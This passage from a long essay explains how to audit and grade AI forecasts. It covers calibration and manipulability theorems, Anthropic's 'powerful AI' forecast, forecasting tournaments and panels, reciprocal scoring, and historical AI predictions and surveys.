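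The result also depends on which statement the auditor grades. Christiano had earlier given less than 4% to a looser version, that the ability would exist by the end of 2025. He explained in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he raised his figure after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds. An auditor who used 4% would get a ratio of 4 and give Yudkowsky twice as many bits as one who used 8%. The 8% is fairer to use because Christiano attached it to exact terms and published it as his final answer.

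In the first version of his post, Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky won, people who had given them equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much. A reader objected that this was far too strong and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as a general rule. Neither man had spent more than a few hours on the question, so the result was weak evidence about the broader theories behind their answers.

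Those theories concern how suddenly AI will transform the world. Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt transition from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he cautioned that few people had invested in software that proves theorems, so a sudden advance there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many companies compete. He also said he would change his mind less if the AI systems didn't solve the hardest problem, and in 2025 they didn't.

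Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold-medal result revealed little new ability, because AI had already solved problems of similar difficulty. That is a good reason for someone who followed the field in 2025 not to be impressed, but it doesn't reduce Yudkowsky's credit, since he gave his probability more than three years earlier, before AI had made this progress.

A listener who started at even odds between Christiano and Yudkowsky would need evidence favoring one by 19 to 1, or about 4.2 bits, to be 95% confident in him. If Yudkowsky's 16% were correct on a long series of similar questions, he would gain one bit on 16% of them and lose about an eighth of a bit on the rest. That averages to a gain of 0.05 bits per question, so he would need about 85 questions. The two had tried to find more disagreements that would resolve in time, and had settled on this one.

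### Whether any test can identify an expert

More data would reduce the role of luck, but theorists have found a problem that remains even with unlimited data. It begins with calibration.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) reviews this work, much of which grew out of Foster and Vohra's 1998 result. It gives the example of weather that alternates between dry and wet days. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. One who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet day is far more useful, but he is not perfectly calibrated because it never rains when he says 10%.

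Foster and Vohra proved that a person who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather. The method requires a long series of forecasts, and the forecaster has to learn the result of each before making the next. The forecaster also has to choose partly at random, so that even an opponent who controlled the weather could not exploit a pattern in the forecasts.

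Their proof treats forecasting as a game against such an opponent. If the forecaster knew the odds the opponent was using, he could be calibrated by announcing them. A theorem about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss then guarantees that some randomized strategy does about as well without knowing them.

#### Sandroni's extension

A tougher test does not solve this if it gives its verdict after a finite number of forecasts and is very likely to pass anyone who states the true probabilities, two properties that most people would want. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni showed that for every such test, a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the subject can use a randomized strategy that is just as likely to pass, whatever happens.

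The theorem assumes that the world could behave in any way, so the tester cannot reject a strange set of forecasts as implausible. Keeping the test secret does not help when there is only one forecaster, since he can prepare for a mixture of all the tests he might face.

Researchers have avoided this result by dropping one of its assumptions. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. But the forecaster has to hand over a complete theory at the start, including what he would have predicted after events that never happened, and no executive will do that. The basic version also needs an infinite series of outcomes. Other researchers assume that the world can behave only in certain ways, so the tester needs some knowledge of the subject.

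*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on what happens. The aim is to find terms that informed forecasters will accept and uninformed ones will refuse.

#### Comparing two forecasters

Comparing two forecasters is easier than testing one alone. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of the two knows the true probabilities, a test based on the likelihood ratio will either identify that person or find that the other's forecasts were nearly as good. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. For example, the auditor counts how often it rained on days when one person said 70% and the other said 40%. An informed forecaster will pass, while an ignorant one will fail except in a narrow range of possible worlds.

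Both results depend on at least one forecaster being informed. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none is, several ignorant forecasters can each pass a comparative test meant to identify someone who knows the truth.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, avoid this by asking only which forecaster is better. If a fair coin decides whether it rains, a forecaster who always says 60% and one who always says 10% are both wrong, but a sensible comparison should eventually favour the first. The paper sets three requirements for such a comparison, including that it ignore the forecasters' identities, and proves that essentially only one method meets them all. That method divides the probability one forecaster gave to everything that happened by the sum of the two forecasters' probabilities. On the Olympiad question, Yudkowsky scores 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or two-thirds,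 which ranks him above Christiano without implying that 16% was the right probability.

A forecaster who knows what a rival will predict can still manipulate a comparison. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, the mathematician Niall MacKay (2025) describes leading his department's football forecasting contest with a few matches left. To protect his lead, he switched to more cautious probabilities, which turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers'. His head of department, in second place, had been copying the bookmakers' odds all along, so their forecasts now nearly matched and the head had little chance of catching up. MacKay concludes that everyone should submit all their forecasts in advance.

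### What an auditor can do with a short record

Adding easy claims raises a forecaster's hit rate, and it can also fake calibration with only a few dozen forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to ten bold claims and only seven come true. She then adds 20 near-certain claims, also at 90%, and they all come true. Her record is now 27 out of 30, or 90%, which is perfect calibration, although she has learned nothing about the bold claims. Foster and Vohra's strategy can fake calibration too, but nobody is likely to use it in interviews because it needs far more forecasts than a public figure makes.

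The best defence is to have someone else choose the questions, and to compare forecasters only on questions that both have answered. MacKay warns that scores from contests about different events cannot be compared fairly. Questions on which the forecasters nearly agreed add little evidence, so an auditor with limited time should look for those on which they disagreed widely.

The auditor should also state how uncertain the result is. If an executive got four of six forecasts right, the hit rate is 67%, but the usual 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about 22% to 96%, even if all six were independent. "Too few forecasts to tell" is a legitimate finding in such cases, and it will be the right one for most executives. A good record on short-term questions also may not carry over to long-term ones.

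It takes far fewer forecasts to discredit extreme confidence than to establish skill. If one person gives an event a 99% chance, another gives it 50%, and it doesn't happen, that single question yields a likelihood ratio of 50 to 1 against the first person. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes David Patterson's statement in 2025 that there was "zero chance" of not having AI capable of doing all jobs by the end of 2026. If the deadline passes without such an AI, that one forecast will be enough to show that he was too certain.

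Failing a calibration test is more informative than passing it. Foster and Vohra quote figures from Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time. Many of those scenarios probably depended on the same few world events, so the effective sample is smaller than it looks. Even so, gaps of 50 points or more are hard to attribute to luck.

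## Judging a forecast before its date arrives

A student choosing a career today cares most about forecasts whose deadlines haven't passed. Nobody can grade those yet, but some of the evidence is available before the deadline.

Open forecasts should stay out of the track record, because a forecast can be on track for years and still fail in its final month. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows this rule. By September 2026 the site had logged 11 forecasts and settled five, one as a hit and four as misses. It labelled three of the other six "on track" but left all six out of the hit rate.

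### Interim indicators

An interim indicator is something measurable before the deadline that helps show whether the forecast will come true. The imaginary hospital director saw a 70% chance of having fewer than 20 radiologists in March 2030. Suppose the hospital stops hiring radiologists in 2028. If such a freeze is 60% likely when the forecast is going to come true and 20% likely when it isn't, it triples the odds from 7:3 to 7:1, and her 70% should rise to about 88%. If the hospital instead buys a better scanner, which it would probably have done anyway, her estimate should hardly change.

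Much AI news does not help decide between competing forecasts. Someone who expects machines to do all office work by 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 may both have predicted next month's record on a coding test. The useful indicators are those for which the two sides wrote down different predictions beforehand.

### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. In a post about them, the company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". As of early December 2026, that period has begun but has months left.

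Ryan Greenblatt examined the forecast in late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, and found weaker versions of it elsewhere. Anthropic's submission said such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic's post credited the forecast to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the essay said only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. Only the "we expect" in Anthropic's post is firm enough to grade, and Greenblatt assumed it meant a probability of about 50%.

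#### The parts of the definition

Amodei's essay describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. His examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult codebases from scratch.

AI now does the first of these. In September 2026 about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*). On 2 December Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*). But mathematics is only one field, and its results are unusually easy to check because a computer can verify a proof within hours. A biologist may wait months for the results of an experiment, and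 there is no agreed test for novels.

In the essay, powerful AI must also be able to do anything a person can do through a computer, more skillfully than the most capable humans. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the nearest measure, a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Despite this large gain, the best model still fell short of an ordinary professional on more than half the projects.

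A third requirement is that the AI can work alone on tasks "that take hours, days, or weeks". Greenblatt points out that this could mean how long the tasks take a human or how long they take the AI. OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, so AI has already worked for days on one problem. If Amodei meant tasks that would take a person weeks, the evidence is much weaker.

Finally, the computers that trained the model should be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Outsiders cannot check this, because it depends on private details of a company's hardware and software.

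#### A test that somebody could fail

Greenblatt turned the description of powerful AI into three abilities. Such an AI could do virtually all AI research and development without human help, the remote part of scientific research for almost any single company or laboratory in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously lacked these abilities at the start of July 2027, a generous reading of "early 2027".

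He thought research on AI itself would be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude, supervised by people, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

How soon 26% could become "virtually all" depends on how the share grows, and two data points are too few to tell. If the share grows by the same number of points in the next six months, it will be about 51% in February 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, on which the odds multiply by the same factor every six months, it will be over 92%. Even 92% under supervision would fall short of Greenblatt's test, and he expects the last few skills to be among the hardest to automate.

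#### Greenblatt's list of steps

Apart from Amodei's remarks about code, Greenblatt knew of no Anthropic forecast of the steps leading to powerful AI, so he wrote his own list, assuming fairly smooth progress. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which something like powerful AI appears in September 2027. In October 2025, he judged that actual progress was about four months behind the scenario, which put it at the scenario's June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from that point to powerful AI, but Anthropic's predicted date was only 17 months away. To meet that date, progress would have to be about 1.6 times as fast as in the scenario.

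| Date | What the list requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take an engineer a day | Anthropic's research staff put their output at about four times what it would be without AI, which the company thought too high |
| June 2026 | Engineers almost 3 times as fast; AI completes most two-week tasks and nearly all one- or two-day tasks | In May, AI reached 80% success on METR's tasks of about three hours |
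| September 2026 | Engineers 5 times as fast; AI completes most tasks of many months | In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks without help |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not yet due |

According to the list, by September AI should have been completing most jobs that take months, but at OpenAI it failed at most jobs that take an afternoon. Those results come from a different company and depend on which tasks its researchers handed over, but the gap is still very large.

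Measures of speed look much better for Anthropic. Greenblatt guessed that if AI made engineers ten times as fast, overall AI progress might be only 1.7 times as fast, because research also needs computing power and ideas. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's October assessment that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. By Greenblatt's conversion, its engineers would be working at ten times their old speed, ahead of the list. The conversion is rough, and METR's estimate has a wide margin of error, so the match may be partly luck.

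Both sets of measures can be right. An engineer who starts ten agents, discards the failures and corrects the rest can get a lot done, even if the agents usually fail without help. Powerful AI has to work without the engineer, so the success rate on unaided work is the better indicator for this forecast.

#### What the evidence does to the odds

Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance and said in advance that he would raise this to perhaps 15% if AI roughly met the June conditions. That would move the odds from about 0.064 to 0.176, so he considered meeting those conditions about 2.8 times as likely if powerful AI was coming by early 2027 as if it was not. The conditions included both fast engineers and long tasks, and the long tasks have not happened.

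But his own expectations were also too low. He extended METR's trend to predict that AI would reach 80% success on three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and it did so in May. He expected AI companies to have revenue of about $100 billion a year by May 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that rate by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

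Anthropic never agreed to Greenblatt's list, and a sudden breakthrough could still produce powerful AI without the intermediate steps, so the forecast cannot be settled yet. It will probably fail Greenblatt's test, but by much less than a sceptic would have guessed when Anthropic made it.

### Two scorecards for *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He wrote that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He also forecast vast computing clusters and a race between the United States and China. Two scorecards from 2026 show how differently people can grade a forecast before its main dates arrive.

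In March 2026 one evaluator had Claude check the essay's claims and score each theme for accuracy. Revenue was the clearest miss in the evaluation, because the essay was read as forecasting $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best available figure was $60 billion. A reader objected that it was not yet April and that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad. The evaluator agreed that the score seemed a bit harsh.

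Waiting a few months would have helped, because nobody could have known in March how the forecast would turn out. If it was about the leading companies combined, it had come true by July, according to the figure Todd cites. But it missed if it was about a single company, since he puts the largest, Anthropic, at around $65 billion in September.

Edison (2026) gave verdicts instead of scores in *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard named after the essay: three claims on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Edison also said what evidence would reverse each verdict. The claim graded "wrong" was that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would fade as the leading companies kept their methods secret. In June the best Chinese open models were about three to six months behind the leaders. Edison would change the verdict back to "open" if the gap exceeded about 18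 months for two model generations in a row.

A rule like this stops a grader from quietly changing the standard later and shows readers how firm the verdict is. Here the verdict would change only if the gap at least tripled and stayed there, so "wrong" is close to final. If a grader can name a plausible event in the next year that would reverse a verdict, "open" is the better label.

A grader who states the rule still has to decide what the essay claimed. One commenter argued that the best models are still proprietary and that investors clearly expect them to stay ahead. Edison replied that the essay's policy advice, which includes guarding models like state secrets, makes sense only if rivals cannot download something nearly as good a few months later. That is a fair reason for choosing the broader reading, and Edison admitted that the verdict depends on that choice. Edison also runs a website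 that publishes the grades, and disclosed that AI probably wrote over 30% of the post.

### Whether early accuracy shows whom to trust later

Before a forecast for 2050 can be checked, a listener might hope to judge the forecaster by their answers to questions about 2025. The largest test of this idea is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or disease, as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about whether humanity would survive the century.

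By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

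Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple baselines, a forecast of no change and an extension of the current trend. The baselines did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend baseline.

#### The questions about AI

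On AI the two groups differed much more. The table shows the probability each gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

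All four questions depended on how fast language models improved, so they are far from independent. If they were independent, the likelihood ratio would be about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If they amount to a single question, it is closer to 3 to 1.

The experts' advantage may also reflect general optimism about technology. On climate, the median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off than superforecasters on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. When people expect new technology to arrive quickly, how good their forecasts look will depend on whether the field speeds up or stalls.

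#### The link with long-run risk

The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-run risks over the coming century. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The views of the best forecasters therefore gave no support to either people who worried about extinction or people who dismissed it.

Skill at short questions may still be useful for long ones. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to stand out from chance. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and some view of long-run risk were 0.3, but only a fifth of the variation in scores on these 38 questions reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck. The measured correlation would then average 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13, and would probably not stand out from chance. More questions resolve in 2030, and the results will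 also show whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight.

#### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest survey about 2025 offers a more direct comparison. Its 421 participants stated when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and half expected this by 2030. Epoch AI compared how accurately this early group and those who expected it later had forecast results on five tests related to AI research. The early group scored −0.014 on average and the late group 0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.39).

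People in the early group forecast higher test scores, but someone can expect human-level AI later without expecting slower progress on tests. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is several decades away, and Epoch AI attributes much of his disagreement with Eli Lifland to their different views of how much test scores reveal. A year of test results cannot resolve that disagreement. Judging it would require measures of useful work, such as the Remote Labor Index or company revenue.

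The participants were also most overconfident about revenue. They could give ranges they considered 80% likely to contain the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, the software test, 87% of the ranges contained the answer, but for revenue only 58% did. Someone who forecasts test scores well may therefore not forecast AI's effects on the economy well, even over the same year.

The survey recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and 90% of participants expected human-level AI by 2040. Hardly any participants expected it in 2100, so the survey provides no evidence about people who do.

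#### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since mid-2025. Few of its questions have reached their deadlines, but events have already overtaken several forecasts. The figures on mathematics come from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), and those on task length come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The other two are from Todd, a member of the panel.

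| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks AI completes with 80% success in METR's test, by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 | Experts 10% | Solved in September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
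| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The task-length forecasts are striking because they were made so recently. The survey opened on 20 April 2026, and METR published the new result before the survey closed.

On the Millennium problem, some panellists gave low numbers because the prize rules require at least two years between a published solution and an award. They were right about the rules. If the forecast were resolved only when the prize was awarded, that could not happen before September 2028, even though the mathematics is done.

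Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He chose the comparisons himself and has argued since early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, which is a reason to check his selection. He also reports his own failures, including giving a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027. He notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

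AI forecasters have the same weakness when the subject is AI. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, so anyone can get a competent second opinion on an open forecast within minutes. Yet in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. A good record on elections and wars evidently does not carry over to forecasts about AI, so a listener should ask for a record in the same field.

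### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasts about the distant future are hard to reward because the forecaster may die before the outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback" and few good stand-ins for long-run outcomes. Karger and Tetlock helped develop reciprocal scoring to get around this problem by rewarding forecasters now for predicting the answers of another group of skilled forecasters.

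Suppose an organiser wants the probability of a catastrophe by 2100. She forms two groups of good forecasters who cannot talk to each other, and asks each person to predict the other group's median answer. She can pay everyone within a week, with larger payments for closer predictions. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and reason well, the best way to predict its answer is to estimate the probability carefully.

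The weakness is that the method doesn't reward accuracy itself. A forecaster might have private evidence that the risk is 30% but expect the other group to settle on 5%. Under a squared penalty, she expects to lose 0.25², or 0.0625, if she answers 30% and nothing if she answers 5%. She will therefore keep her evidence to herself, when the organiser wanted her to reveal it. If both groups share a mistaken habit, such as treating any dramatic change as very unlikely, the method rewards them for keeping it.

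Scoring forecasters on how well they predict a skilled group's answer has a serious weakness for AI questions, because the group itself can be wrong. In the 2022 tournament, a person who predicted the superforecasters' answer perfectly would have said 2.3% for the Olympiad gold medal. The method is safer where the group has already done well on the same kind of question and its members have little private evidence.

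LEAP uses a related method for artificial general intelligence, asking for the chance that more than half of its panellists will agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. The median expert says 80%. This is better than pure reciprocal scoring because the future panel will have seen what AI can do by then. But the numbers are easy to misread. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still predict that 20% of panellists will call it rapid, which doesn't mean they see a 20% chance of rapid progress. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute made this general kind of mistake when presenting one question and corrected it after readers complained.

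### Consistency of revisions

A forecaster's changes of mind are also evidence, and they arrive long before the outcome. The basic principle is that nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If a forecaster says 40% today but expects to say 60% next month, she already has a reason to say something higher now. In symbols, her forecast today should equal the average of what she expects to say later:

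p(today) = E[p(later)]

One way to check a forecaster's consistency is to add up the squares of all her revisions, including the final jump to 1 or 0. If she is consistent and starts at probability p, the sum should on average be p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a start of 30%.

Suppose she goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30%, up to 60%, down to 30% and finally to 0 when the event fails to happen. Each change is 30 points, so the squared changes add up to 5 × 0.09, or 0.45. If her total over many questions is more than twice the expected figure, she is overreacting to news. Suppose instead that she climbs from 30% to 100% in seven equal steps, for a total of only 0.07. If this happens often, she is reacting too slowly and spreading one piece of news over many revisions. A single question can't prove either problem, because even a perfect forecaster's total will vary.

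#### Dates that keep moving

Forecasts of a date need more care, because a forecaster's median date can move later without any mistake on their part. Suppose an invention has a 10% chance of arriving in each year. The median wait is then about 6.6 years, and it will still be 6.6 years next year if the invention hasn't come. A forecaster who says "about seven years away" for a decade could therefore be consistent. But after 20 years without the invention, listeners should start to doubt the 10%, since a wait that long had only a 12% chance. A constant yearly chance can't explain the forecasts of someone who is confident every year that the invention will arrive by the following year, as Elon Musk has been about self-driving cars.

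The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions, so outsiders can examine them. Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates for automated coding later during 2025, then earlier in April 2026, when they wrote, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo moved his dates earlier again in August, but two revisions in a row will go the same way half the time by chance.

A reader asked AI Futures Project whether its uncertainty should shrink over the next year. The group answered that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that it could easily grow if progress slowed, because the possible dates would then spread over many more years. Forecasters can also revise a forecast because they have corrected their method, as when critics found mistakes in the group's 2025 model. An auditor should log these revisions separately from those caused by news, because a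 series of corrections that all move the forecast in one direction suggests a bias in how the forecaster builds models.

#### A whole group moving one way

LEAP asked experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

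One shift like this could be a sensible response to surprising news, but superforecasters underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament and again in the panel's 2025 and 2026 surveys. By the third time, an observer could have guessed the direction of the next revision, so the superforecasters should have made it already. Alexander reports that some experts deny the problem exists, and he and Todd write mainly about the failures. Still, the errors come from different years, which makes a real bias more likely.

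Passing a revision test is weak evidence of knowledge. Someone who answers 50% to every question and never changes her answer would pass, because she has no predictable revisions.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Most listeners will not run any of these tests, but they still have to decide whom to believe when two experts disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a lay person can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

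Goldman knew that a lay person often cannot follow experts' arguments. But the lay person can see whether each expert answers the other's objections. Greenblatt answered objections well when he set out five arguments for faster progress than he expected, replied to each, and said which he found most persuasive. A skilled debater can also seem to do this well while being wrong, so a listener should give more credit for answering a strong objection than for speaking smoothly.

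Relying on how many experts agree is even riskier. Goldman argues that a second expert who agrees adds weight only if he would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. A thousand disciples who repeat whatever their teacher says add none. In AI, hundreds of forecasters draw on the same METR graph, so if METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work, they will all be wrong together. The median LEAP expert, assuming that general AI arrives this century, expects the panel to recognise it in 2050. That counts against Anthropic's date, but by less than it would if the experts had made their forecasts independently.

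Appraisals include degrees, prizes and the opinions of colleagues. Hinton had the best of these, and his forecast about radiologists was still wrong. The superforecasters' title is also an appraisal, and they earned it, but on questions about other subjects. A listener should ask what the prize or title was for.

Anthropic sells AI, so it gains when people believe its products will soon be worth much more. Greenblatt works for an organisation that studies AI risks and would hardly benefit from saying the danger is further off, which makes his scepticism a little more credible.

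Goldman thought track records might be the lay person's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may later become one that anybody can check. In his example, a lay person who can't calculate when an eclipse will occur can still go outside on the predicted day and see whether it happens.

Both sides have short track records and have erred in opposite directions. Amodei's forecast about code came true late on the stricter reading of Anthropic's own work. Greenblatt's forecasts for task length and revenue were more than half a year too slow. Someone who has to plan now can put the chance of powerful AI by mid-2027 above Greenblatt's original 6%, because progress has been faster than he forecast, and well below the 50% he attributed to Anthropic, because agents still fail most long tasks on their own.

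## What audits of AI forecasts have found

In audits of AI forecasts, the direction of the error depends on who made the forecast, what kind of claim it was, and how the auditor found it. People often sum up these audits by saying that executives expect things too early and forecasters expect them too late, which is partly true.

### Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, made some of the earliest dated forecasts about AI. In a 1957 lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell, he said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the lecture. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any work a person can do by 1985, but they still aren't.

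Nobody disputes that Simon made these forecasts, but Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, later said that the journalist Brad Darrach had misquoted him in his best-known one. Darrach's article, published in *Life* magazine in November 1970, quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. An auditor can grade the printed forecast, which failed, but should mark its authorship as disputed. A more reliable source is Minsky's own 1967 book, in which he wrote that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. That forecast was also wrong on any ordinary reading of "a generation".

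Many of their colleagues were more cautious, and an auditor who works from famous quotations will miss them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a poll from about 1972 of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Asked how long human-level AI would take, 1% said ten years, 17% said 20, and 25% said more than 50. The full set of published figures adds up to only 62%, so they are a rough guide. At a 2006 conference for the field's 50th anniversary, 41% of those who voted said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

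### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed a much larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers had found by searching the literature back to 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each of these into a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

The predicted dates tended to fall 16 to 25 years after the forecast, as they did for 21 of the 62 forecasts labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed were similar. One explanation is that 20 years is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far off for a miss to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for a popular theory that people expect AI just in time to save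 them from dying. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison of experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached the prediction. In that column, the label "expert authority" covered both experts who gave no reasons and other people who relied on experts. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

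Armstrong then regrouped the forecasters. The share who expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years was 54% among researchers working specifically on general AI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. These differences contradicted the claim that experts and non-experts give the same dates. Forecasts still clustered in that range in some groups, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

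AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the collection cut from 95 forecasts to 65 by removing duplicates and survey results. It also compares public statements with surveys of similar people. AI researchers who had spoken publicly since 2000 had a median date of 2051, while those who answered a set of interview questions had a median of 2062. Across several comparisons, public statements were roughly a decade earlier. People with exciting views are more likely to volunteer them, so an auditor who collects quotations will make a field look more optimistic than it is.

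### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey reduces this problem because it also reaches people who would never have made a public forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, of whom 352 replied. Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, with 2,778 researchers taking part in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the results. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast put the chance at 50%.

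| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date barely moved in six years, then jumped 13 years closer in one. ChatGPT had come out between the last two surveys.

#### The smaller milestones

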